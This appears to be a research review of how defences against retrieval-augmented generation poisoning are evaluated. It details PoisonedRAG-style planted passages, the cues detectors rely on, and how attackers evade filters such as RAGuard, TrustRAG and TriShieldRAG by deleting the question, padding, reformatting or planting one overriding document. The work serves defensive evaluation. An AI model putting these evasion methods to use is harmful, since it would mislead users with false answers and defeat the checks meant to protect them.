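The poisoned passages contain the question 100% of the time because the attack is designed that way. The code that Zou and colleagues released adds the question to the front of each false passage, but their data files contain the passages without it. Two teams can therefore both report testing on PoisonedRAG when only one of them included the question.

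To show how well these cues identify planted documents, Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude detectors. One checks whether a document contains the question and breaks ties by the share of the question's words that appear in the document. The other counts words and treats short documents as suspect. On the medical corpus, both caught every planted document. The length detector flagged no clean documents, and the question detector flagged 0.5% of them. On Natural Questions, the length detector caught no planted documents, while the question detector again caught all of them and flagged 2.5% of the clean ones.

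A perfect score on the medical corpus is therefore no evidence that a filter can detect false claims. It doesn't prove that the filter relies on the cues either. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to remove a cue and run the filter again.

### Deleting the question

In the main experiment, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of the original PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, down from 99%. The ROC-AUC of RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

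The table shows results for PoisonedRAG in all four corpora. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, in percent, at the threshold or rule the filter would use in practice. The learned classifier uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Natural Questions, question included | Natural Questions, question deleted | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 0.5 | 6.2 / 0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0 |
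| RAGuard | 19.1 / 6.5 | 76.3 / 6.1 | 0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 10.4 | 7.8 / 10.8 |
| DRS | 85.4 / 15.4 | 93.0 / 16.4 | 70.0 / 3.5 | 83.3 / 9.4 | 81.6 / 12.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0 / 14.9 | 7.0 / 15.3 | 0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 / 2.5 | 17.2 / 11.7 | 0 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 33.9 / 2.9 |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8 / 0.5 | 98.9 / 0.9 | 49.6 / 0 | 78.8 / 15.0 | 34.3 / 0 |
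| Contradiction filter | 93.5 / 45.8 | 86.6 / 38.8 | 100 / 18.5 | 96.1 / 53.2 | 79.3 / 50.7 |
| Learned classifier | 1.5 / 1.0 | 11.8 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.2 / 5.9 |
| Contains the question (crude) | 0 / 2.5 | 88.2 / 2.3 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 29.8 | 7.7 / 2.9 |
| Short length (crude) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0 |

RAGuard flags texts that are unusually similar to the question or whose two halves differ sharply in perplexity. Pasting the question in front of a passage can affect both measures. Removing the pasted question hardly changed RAGuard's false-positive rate, so the extra misses don't come from a more lenient threshold.

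Even with the question in place, RAGuard's miss rate was well above the 4% that Cheng and colleagues report for Natural Questions. They tested an attacker who knows the retriever. The common test also did not use RAGuard exactly as published, because Kumar and Sahaym set the thresholds from clean texts that the retriever had returned for other questions, whereas Cheng and colleagues used random texts from the corpus.

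The 93% also depends on corpus size. In the full Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million texts, Zou and colleagues found that planted passages made up 96% of the top five results when they included the question and 48% when they didn't. On HotpotQA, the share barely changed. Leaving out the question can therefore reduce the number of planted passages retrieved from a large corpus, but the 2024 attack still succeeded on most Natural Questions queries without it.

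### A cue that survives the deletion

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less than RAGuard because they detect planted passages by their similarity to each other. That similarity is also a construction cue, since the attack plants five versions of the same false claim. Deleting the question doesn't remove this cue, and neither of the two checks measures it.

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for these two filters on the original passages. In sets of five clean and five planted passages, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted ones with the question and 98.0% without it. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%.

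A second version of this test gave the filters only the five highest-ranked passages, as their own programs do. With the question included, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned no passages for 84. Its 99% removal rate therefore comes mostly from removing every passage, which keeps out the false claim but leaves the model with no documents.

A detector's miss rate can rise while the system becomes safer. Deleting the question lowered RAGDefender's removal rate from 71% to 60%, but the number of planted passages that got through also fell, from 1.37 to 0.97 per question, because the retriever had returned only half as many.

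TrustRAG's false-positive rates differ widely between studies. On Natural Questions, its first stage flagged 12% to 15% of the clean passages here, compared with 55% in tests by Cheng and colleagues. They describe also running TrustRAG's later assessment stage, which may explain part of the gap because Zhou and colleagues designed that stage to discard irrelevant documents as well as conflicting ones. But the first stage alone flagged two thirds of the clean financial documents, so its miss rate of 0.9% is not much of an achievement.

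The contradiction filter did worst, missing at least 79% of the planted documents while flagging up to 53% of the clean ones. When five of ten documents are planted and agree with each other, they can easily form the largest group without conflicts. The test also put this method at a disadvantage, because the filter follows ReliabilityRAG but leaves out the step where a language model answers from each document before the comparison.

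### Padding, and the problem with filler

Removing the length cue is harder than deleting a question, because the text added to lengthen a document can also affect the detector. Kumar and Sahaym padded the short medical documents to a normal length with three kinds of filler: sentences from clean documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and invented words. They left the false claim unchanged.

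With clean sentences as filler, the perplexity filter's miss rate rose from 6% to 36% and RAGuard's from 0% to 52%. With shuffled words, neither filter missed any planted documents, so length alone does not explain the misses. The clean sentences had lowered the planted documents' average perplexity, while the shuffled words raised it. An earlier draft of the study had led with the perplexity filter's collapse, but that claim was withdrawn after tests with the other fillers.

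TrustRAG's first stage and the learned classifier failed with every filler. TrustRAG missed 78% to 84% of the padded documents, probably because each one contained different filler, which made the near-copies less alike.

The effect of each cue also differed between corpora. For the learned classifier, removing the question raised the miss rate by 42 points on the financial corpus but by only 1 point on the medical one. Padding raised it by 98 points on the medical corpus and 1 point on the financial one. A researcher who removed only the question from the medical documents would conclude that the classifier had learned something more meaningful, when it was only relying on length.

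Mohanty and colleagues saw a similar failure in TriShieldRAG, which scores documents for suspicion before admitting them to the corpus. When they left the verbatim question out of the planted documents and gave each one a plausible title, the score fell from 0.5 to 0, and all 500 got in. This shows that the check was fragile, but because they changed both features at once, it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

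### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Suppose a classifier gives clean documents scores below 0.01 and planted ones scores near 0.99, and flags everything above 0.5. If padding lowers the planted scores to 0.05, the classifier flags nothing, but ROC-AUC stays at 1 because every planted document still ranks above every clean one.

Something similar happened with the learned classifier on the medical corpus. The table compares its ranking with its miss rate at two thresholds, the fixed one of 0.5 and one that would flag 5% of the clean documents.

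| Planted documents | ROC-AUC | Missed at the fixed threshold | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Padded with invented words | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0% |
| Padded with shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Padded with clean sentences | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57.0% |
| Padded, and question deleted | about 0.5 | 100% | about 96% |

With invented words as filler, the classifier still separated planted from clean documents almost perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. With shuffled words, the ranking was worse but still useful. At the fixed threshold, the classifier let 94% of the planted documents reach the prompt. It flagged no clean documents, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch about two thirds of the planted ones.

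In the last row, the classifier ranks documents no better than chance, so no threshold can help. Guessing would miss 95% of the planted documents at a 5% false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym call the first kind of failure calibration collapse and the second signal collapse.

They tried to repair the threshold by setting it at a percentile of the scores of clean documents from other questions. For planted documents padded with clean sentences, the miss rate fell from 98.3% but was still 75.0%, and the false positive rate rose by 1.5 points. When both cues were gone, the method lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points.

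A detector can also have a respectable ROC-AUC and still be useless at low false-positive rates. On the original Natural Questions passages, the crude length detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.806, yet it missed every planted passage at a 5% false-positive rate. The planted passages were typically 36 words long, shorter than most clean ones. But the shortest 5% of clean passages had eight words or fewer, so a detector that flags the shortest passages first would reach a 5% false-positive rate before it flagged any planted passage.

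*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same gap in detectors that use a language model's internal state to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety rules. With Mistral, detection of one family of jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100% at a nominal 5% false-positive rate, depending on which reference examples the researchers drew. The ROC-AUC for all the families together stayed fairly stable.

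*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt injection detectors, reports each detector's error rates at its default threshold, its ROC-AUC, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The last matters most when attacks are rare. The study sets the 1% threshold using the same harmless texts on which it then tests the detectors. It acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, where an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

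Choosing the best threshold using the labels is still a useful diagnostic, because if even that threshold performs badly, the problem lies in the scores. Shire and Kim did this for prompt injection detectors that raised too many alarms on harmless security texts, and the best threshold did not resolve the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. They attribute the false alarms to where such texts fall on the score scale, not to poor ranking. But if no threshold separates these texts from attacks, the detector also ranks them poorly relative to attacks, however well it ranks ordinary texts.

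### When a test cannot compare thresholds

An easy test also prevents researchers from finding out which threshold is best. On the unaltered medical documents, the learned classifier gave every document a score close to 0 or 1, with none between the thresholds under comparison, so a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is gives the same decisions as one fixed at 0.5.

In 26 combinations of corpus, attack and alteration, Kumar and Sahaym compared the fixed threshold, the cost-based one, and the cost-based one adjusted for the source's reputation. All three made identical decisions in 12 combinations. In two of those 12, the fixed and cost-based thresholds were the same by definition because the researchers had set the costs of both errors equal.

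The choice of threshold did matter where scores were less extreme. On padded legal documents, the cost-based threshold reduced total harm per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585, counting one wrongly blocked document as 1. It lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but roughly doubled the false-positive rate, from 4.1% to 8.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm assigned to each type of error, which the researchers chose for illustration.

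### What 21 published evaluations tested

To see how common these cues are, Kumar and Sahaym examined the papers, programs and data behind 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning.

| Planted text | Evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the question word for word | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, TRIS, TriShieldRAG |
| Has an unusual length or repeated passages instead | 5 | ReliabilityRAG, RobustRAG, D-SCAN, AV Filter |
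| Uses another construction without the question | 2 | GMTP |
| Construction unclear from the published material | 6 | RAGuard, RevPRAG, DRS |

In the D-SCAN evaluation, the planted documents had 119 to 162 words and every clean one had exactly 100. Counting words would separate them with a ROC-AUC of 0.999, higher than any result reported for D-SCAN itself. D-SCAN divides attention by document length, so it may not benefit from this difference, but the evaluation can't rule out that it does. ReliabilityRAG repeated the false passage ten times in its question-answering tests.

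Cues in the test set matter most for filters that inspect the text or its embedding and are supported only by a low error rate. They do not invalidate defences in the table such as RobustRAG, whose certificate holds whatever the wording of the planted passage.

Twelve evaluations give no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. These appear to include RobustRAG's, although RobustRAG has no such rate because it doesn't classify documents. Only one evaluation reports a ranking measure such as ROC-AUC. Three describe tests without the question, but they report only how often the attack succeeded, not how many clean documents the filter removed. The TrustRAG paper describes leaving out the question as its default, but the released program has no option to do so.

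Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers publish the two checks with their results, remove at least two cues separately, and report the changes that had no effect as well as those that did. They also want filters compared at the same false-positive rate. A test should also measure whether the retriever still returns an altered document, because a document that never reaches the prompt hasn't evaded detection. On the medical corpus, padding the documents and deleting the question let every planted document that still reached the classifier pass, but the retriever returned only 18% of the planted documents.

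### How far the results reach

The test used 40 questions per corpus. If each question is treated as independent, a miss rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The rise in RAGuard's miss rate from 19% to 76% is far too large to be due to chance, but many smaller differences in the results table could be due to chance. The five repetitions add little information because the retrieved documents were nearly the same each time.

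All the results come from one small embedding model, with no second model to rerank the documents. The corpora are about a hundredth the size of those in the 2024 study. The thresholds for several filters were set using at most 200 clean documents. A threshold at the 99th percentile of 200 scores depends on the two or three highest, so a different sample could change it considerably.

The researchers ran their own implementations of seven published methods, and also ran the released code only for TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender. Errors in such implementations can be serious. An earlier version of DRS flagged 94.5% of the clean medical documents because the researchers had fitted it to too few examples. Correcting this reduced the rate to 3.5%.

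The generated documents are also easier to detect than the original ones in ways that neither check measures. The perplexity filter missed every original PoisonedRAG passage but only 6% of the medical documents generated from templates. The low miss rates on the medical, financial and legal corpora would therefore probably be higher if a language model had written the documents.

The two checks have limited predictive value. For each combination of corpus, attack and defence, Kumar and Sahaym compared the predicted effect of removing the cue with the actual effect. The predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases, which is little better than chance. They argue that the checks instead indicate which corpora make detection look easy, but four corpora are too few to confirm this. A high containment rate is a good reason to delete the question and rerun the test, but it doesn't show which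 filters will fail.

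## How detectors fare when the attacker changes the text

An attacker who learns that a filter checks for a copied question can leave the question out. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who knows about a defence and changes the planted text to get past it. Kumar and Sahaym removed cues like the copied question to find out what filters rely on. An attacker has a harder job than they did, because the changed text must still reach the model's top-k retrieved documents and lead it to give the attacker's answer. A test of an adaptive attack therefore has to measure the final answers as well as the filter's errors.

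### TriShieldRAG against fixed and changed text

Mohanty and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on TriShieldRAG, which has three layers: a check on documents entering the corpus, a trust ranking of the retrieved documents, and a vote among three language models. For each question, they planted five false passages from the 2024 attack and retrieved five documents. The adaptive attacker changed only the formatting of the passages. The table gives the attack success rate.

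| Defence | Natural Questions, fixed | Natural Questions, changed | HotpotQA, fixed | HotpotQA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% | 85% | 85% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

The entrance check accounts for nearly all of the drop from 79% to 1%. It removed the planted text for 99 of the 100 questions in every run. But every planted document scored exactly 0.5, all from one signal, and the check blocked them only because it flags scores that equal its threshold. After the formatting change, all 500 planted documents passed the check on each of three corpora. The part of the check meant to flag unusual embeddings never ran because the program lacked a step it needed, so a complete version might do better.

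Tests of TriShieldRAG show no protection against the changed text and only weak evidence that it harms answers. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that it actively harms answers on Natural Questions, because the attack success rate of 62% hardly changed over four runs. But all four runs used the same 100 questions, so the published results for each question are more useful. The attacker's answer appeared in more runs with TriShieldRAG than without it on 22 questions, and in fewer on 7. If the questions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the increase in the attack success rate is roughly 0 to 14 percentage points. On HotpotQA, the rate fell by one point.

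TriShieldRAG does better in the comparison if the attacker can choose the better attack for each system. On Natural Questions, the new formatting cut the attack success rate without a defence from 79% to 56%, probably because the retriever returned fewer of the planted texts. An attacker would therefore keep the original format against an undefended system, succeeding 79% of the time, and switch to the new one against TriShieldRAG, succeeding 62% of the time. By this measure, the entrance check lowers the attack success rate by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA. A disguise that doesn't reduce retrieval of the planted texts could remove that advantage. In the tests of TRIS, the retriever still returned almost all the planted documents when attackers paraphrased the question.

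### Why the later layers failed together

TriShieldRAG's second and third layers were supposed to catch what the first missed. Both judge the same retrieved set, so planted text that dominates it can mislead both.

Mohanty and colleagues expected the trust ranking's consistency score, which is based on shared words, to favour honest documents until planted ones made up half of the set. They found that planted documents began to outscore honest ones at 21.4% of the set on Natural Questions, 25.1% on HotpotQA and 55.8% on MS-MARCO. If five documents are retrieved, two planted ones are therefore enough to outscore the honest ones on the first two corpora, and three are enough on MS-MARCO.

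The reversal comes early because planted documents repeat the same claim in similar words, while honest documents cover different aspects of the subject. Suppose two planted documents share 80% of their words with the rest of the set and three honest ones share 50%. Consistency has a weight of 0.35, so the planted documents gain 0.105 in trust over the honest ones. If relevance were equal, the honest documents' 0.18 advantage from the source labels would keep them ahead, but without the labels the planted ones would rank first. Even with the labels, when four of the five documents were planted, a planted document ranked first for 63% of HotpotQA questions, 32% of Natural Questions and 12% of MS-MARCO questions.

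An operator cannot yet predict the point of reversal. Mohanty and colleagues proposed the formula

$$\rho^*\approx\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_p+\sigma_c},$$

where $\rho^*$ is the planted share at which the ranking reverses, $\sigma_p$ is the average overlap in words among planted documents and $\sigma_c$ the average among clean ones. Before measuring MS-MARCO, they predicted a value below 0.214, but the result was 0.558. They had expected web pages to be more varied than Wikipedia, when in fact the short web snippets share a lot of standard wording. Putting the measured overlaps into the formula gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508 for the three corpora, which matches none of the results well. The measurement itself was fairly stable. Two separate halves of the Natural Questions set gave 0.209 and 0.219.

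The vote among three models has a similar weakness. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong on only about 10%, but if all three make the same errors, the vote is still wrong on 20%. Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, to make shared errors less likely, but all three read the same documents. The table shows the results on Natural Questions as the number of planted documents that had passed the entrance check rose.

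| Planted documents among five | Attack success rate | Average agreement of the models | Questions on which a retry dropped an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement was highest when every document was planted and nearly every answer was wrong, and almost as high when no document was planted. High agreement therefore shows that the documents are consistent with each other, whether or not they are right.

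In the last column, the retry after a disagreement dropped no honest documents when three or more documents were planted. It dropped them most often when none were planted, because the models had phrased the same fact differently. These results cast doubt on one of Mohanty and colleagues' explanations, that the retry discards the honest documents and leaves the models with mostly planted text.

Voting may explain more. On several questions, Claude answered correctly or pointed out the conflict, but the two smaller models outvoted it. The undefended system used a single model. If that model was the strongest of the three, voting alone could have raised the attack success rate.

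Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG's method of answering from each passage separately sounder, but it helps only if the retriever returns enough unpoisoned passages. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted five texts from the 2024 attack for each question, and RobustRAG still gave the attacker's answer to 73–95% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the model.

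### A second search and an attacker who knows the filter

ShieldRAG, the system that Wei and colleagues propose, tries to bring in documents that the first search missed:

1. It drops retrieved documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The model answers the question from each remaining document separately.
3. The system rewrites the question around each of these answers and searches again, leaving out the documents it has already used.
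4. The model extracts well-supported claims from the new documents and combines them with what it remembers from training.

Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG on planted documents from three attacks at once, so that the documents would not all resemble each other. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with five planted documents per question. In the last row, the model answers without retrieved documents.

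| System | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA attack success | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 88% | 30% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 12% | 84% | 29% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 45% | 21% | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 57% | 14% | 77% | 5% |
| No documents | 56% | – | 81% | – |

ShieldRAG did better than the other defences, but under this attack it was about as accurate as the model without any documents. With no poisoned documents planted, its accuracy was 63% on HotpotQA and 87% on Natural Questions, so the documents helped only when they were clean. The model can also answer most of these questions from memory, which it could not do for questions about yesterday's news or a company's internal files.

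When the second search did not exclude the first set of documents, it returned planted text for 96% of Natural Questions instead of 58%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 19%.

Wei and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions and Llama 3.1 8B to test an attacker who knew the retriever and the filter's thresholds and could rewrite the planted documents up to ten times per question. The number of planted documents that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question, and the share of questions with planted text in the second search rose from 56% to 65%. The attack success rate rose from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%.

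The filter therefore let through about twice as many planted documents, while the attack success rate rose by only about a third, so the later steps still protected many answers. The increase of 7 in 100 questions could be partly due to chance, although the rate rose each time the attacker got more attempts. The attacker adapted only to the filter. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who learns from the final answers or plants separate documents for the second search to find. ShieldRAG also makes an average of nine model calls per question and takes nearly five times as long as plain RAG.

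### Attacks that need one document

An attacker can also change the number of planted documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one document per question, written to override conflicting documents instead of outnumbering them. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The ranges cover two versions of CorruptRAG.

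| Defence | One document from the 2024 attack | One CorruptRAG document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 95–97% |
| Rewriting the question before the search | 65% | 90–91% |
| Adding documents with the correct answer | 14% | 80–81% |

Adding correct documents works well against the 2024 attack but does little against CorruptRAG, which also succeeded about as often with 30 retrieved documents as with five. This limits any defence that relies on diluting the planted text.

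Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to flag poisoned documents. It flagged 95% of the poisoned documents that contained direct instructions and 1% of clean ones. In the CorruptRAG test, it flagged 10% of the poisoned documents and 20% of the clean ones. The attack success rate stayed at 92% to 94%.

None of the tested defences compares the documents with each other. For a filter that does, such as ReliabilityRAG, a single document that contradicts the rest should be the easiest case, if enough of the rest answer the question. But in a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

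Tests of defences against a single planted document are fairly new. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) describes this setting as largely unexplored in earlier work on defences. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests another one-document attack against five defences, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG, but does not assume that the attacker knows which defence is in use.

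### Whether catching documents protects answers

A detector's recall can be a poor guide to how many answers it protects. Suppose a filter has an 80% chance of catching each of five planted passages, independently of the others. It would remove all five for only 33% of questions. To remove all five for 95% of questions, it would have to catch 99% of the passages.

An attack can succeed even if a filter misses only one planted passage. Dahal and Xiong took cases where an attack with five planted passages had succeeded and gave the model each planted passage alone. At least one of the five produced the attacker's answer by itself in all 96 cases on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on Natural Questions. The harm from a missed passage also depends on the other passages the filter lets through. TriShieldRAG's 13% attack success rate with one planted document among five suggests that clean passages can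 weaken the effect.

Dahal and Xiong compare four answers to each question: from clean and from poisoned retrieval, each with and without a defence. The comparison separates the attacker's answers that a defence prevents from those it introduces. The net benefit is

$$N=P-J,$$

where $P$ is the share of questions on which the attacker's answer disappears when the defence is on, and $J$ the share on which it appears only with the defence. The table counts the answers, out of 100 on HotpotQA, that contained the attacker's words.

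| Retrieved passages | No defence | Adapted TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage | 60 | 60 |

With TrustRAG, the attack succeeded on 10 fewer poisoned questions, although counting the answers that contain the attacker's words shows no difference. Those words disappeared from 20 answers and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 answers with and without TrustRAG, and confirmed that it prevented the attack in 16 of the first group but caused it to succeed in only 6 of the second. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

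Such mentions of a wrong answer may also explain part of the rise from 17 to 29 on clean retrieval. On a separate set of ordinary questions, TrustRAG's answers were typically about 170 words long, easily long enough to include one.

The scoring method can change which defence looks better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the attacker's words appeared in 46 answers with TrustRAG and 42 with a keyword defence adapted from RobustRAG. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, it counted 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for the keyword defence. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

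Detectors also respond differently to the number of planted passages. On HotpotQA, the score-gap detector stopped 59 of 60 bad answers with one planted passage but none of 96 with five, and its ROC-AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. On Natural Questions, it stopped 32 of 64 with one and 1 of 92 with five. A single planted passage's similarity score stands out from the rest, but with five, every retrieved passage is planted and there is no clean passage for comparison. Even at a permitted false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors tested stopped more than 4 of the 96 HotpotQA answers from the five-passage attack.

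Another of those detectors flags a set when its lowest similarity score is unusually low. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.000, so every poisoned set had a higher minimum than every clean one. Flagging high minimums would have separated them perfectly. Dahal and Xiong left the rule unchanged because reversing it after seeing the attack would have fitted the detector to that attack. An operator could flag both unusually low and unusually high minimums from the start, though an attacker might then look for a number of planted passages that puts the minimum between the two thresholds.

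TrustRAG has the opposite pattern because its clustering stage looks for near-copies. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, it prevented 65 answers containing the attacker's words and introduced one. A score-gap detector and a clustering filter might therefore each catch attacks the other misses, but Dahal and Xiong did not test them together.

Some planted passages produce the false answer only when combined with a genuine passage. Dahal and Xiong tried such passages on 311 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 27 cases, 7 of which needed both the planted and the genuine passage. With a larger model, no case needed both. This attack is weak at present, but it shows why checking each document separately can miss an attack.

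A defense can block the attacker's answer without giving the user a useful one. The score-gap detector protects the user by refusing to answer. TrustRAG answers, but the judge could not decide whether 147 of its 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so the study cannot show how many useful answers are lost by using TrustRAG.

### What a sound test reports

A test should first show that the attack works on the undefended system. Liu and colleagues describe a study of a different threat, in which attackers try to reconstruct private documents from their embeddings. The attack recovered almost nothing from clinical notes even without a defence, so a low score with the defence on did not show that the defence worked.

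A test must also confirm that the changed text gets past the detector. Mohanty and colleagues ran every altered document through TriShieldRAG's entrance check beforehand and set their program to stop the experiment if the check blocked any. The test also has to report how many altered documents the retriever returned. To measure a defence's value, researchers should compare the best attack they can find on the defended system with the best they can find on the undefended one.

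An evaluation should vary the number of planted documents from one to enough to fill the top-k. For each number, it should report the detector's miss rate and false-positive rate, the wrong answers the detector prevented and introduced, and the share of questions it refused. It should count an attack as successful only when the answer endorses the false claim, and report undecided cases separately. Accuracy on clean questions shows how much the defence harms performance when there is no attack. Accuracy without any documents provides a baseline for judging whether the retrieved text still helps under attack, as the ShieldRAG results illustrate.

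Each result also needs a margin of error. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies and had serious concerns about how 61% of them dealt with uncertainty, often because the studies gave a single figure with no interval. They had few concerns about adaptive testing in 48 of the studies, yet 92% of all the studies reported that their method improved protection. They had few concerns about independent testing in only one study, since researchers nearly always test their own defences against attacks they set up themselves.
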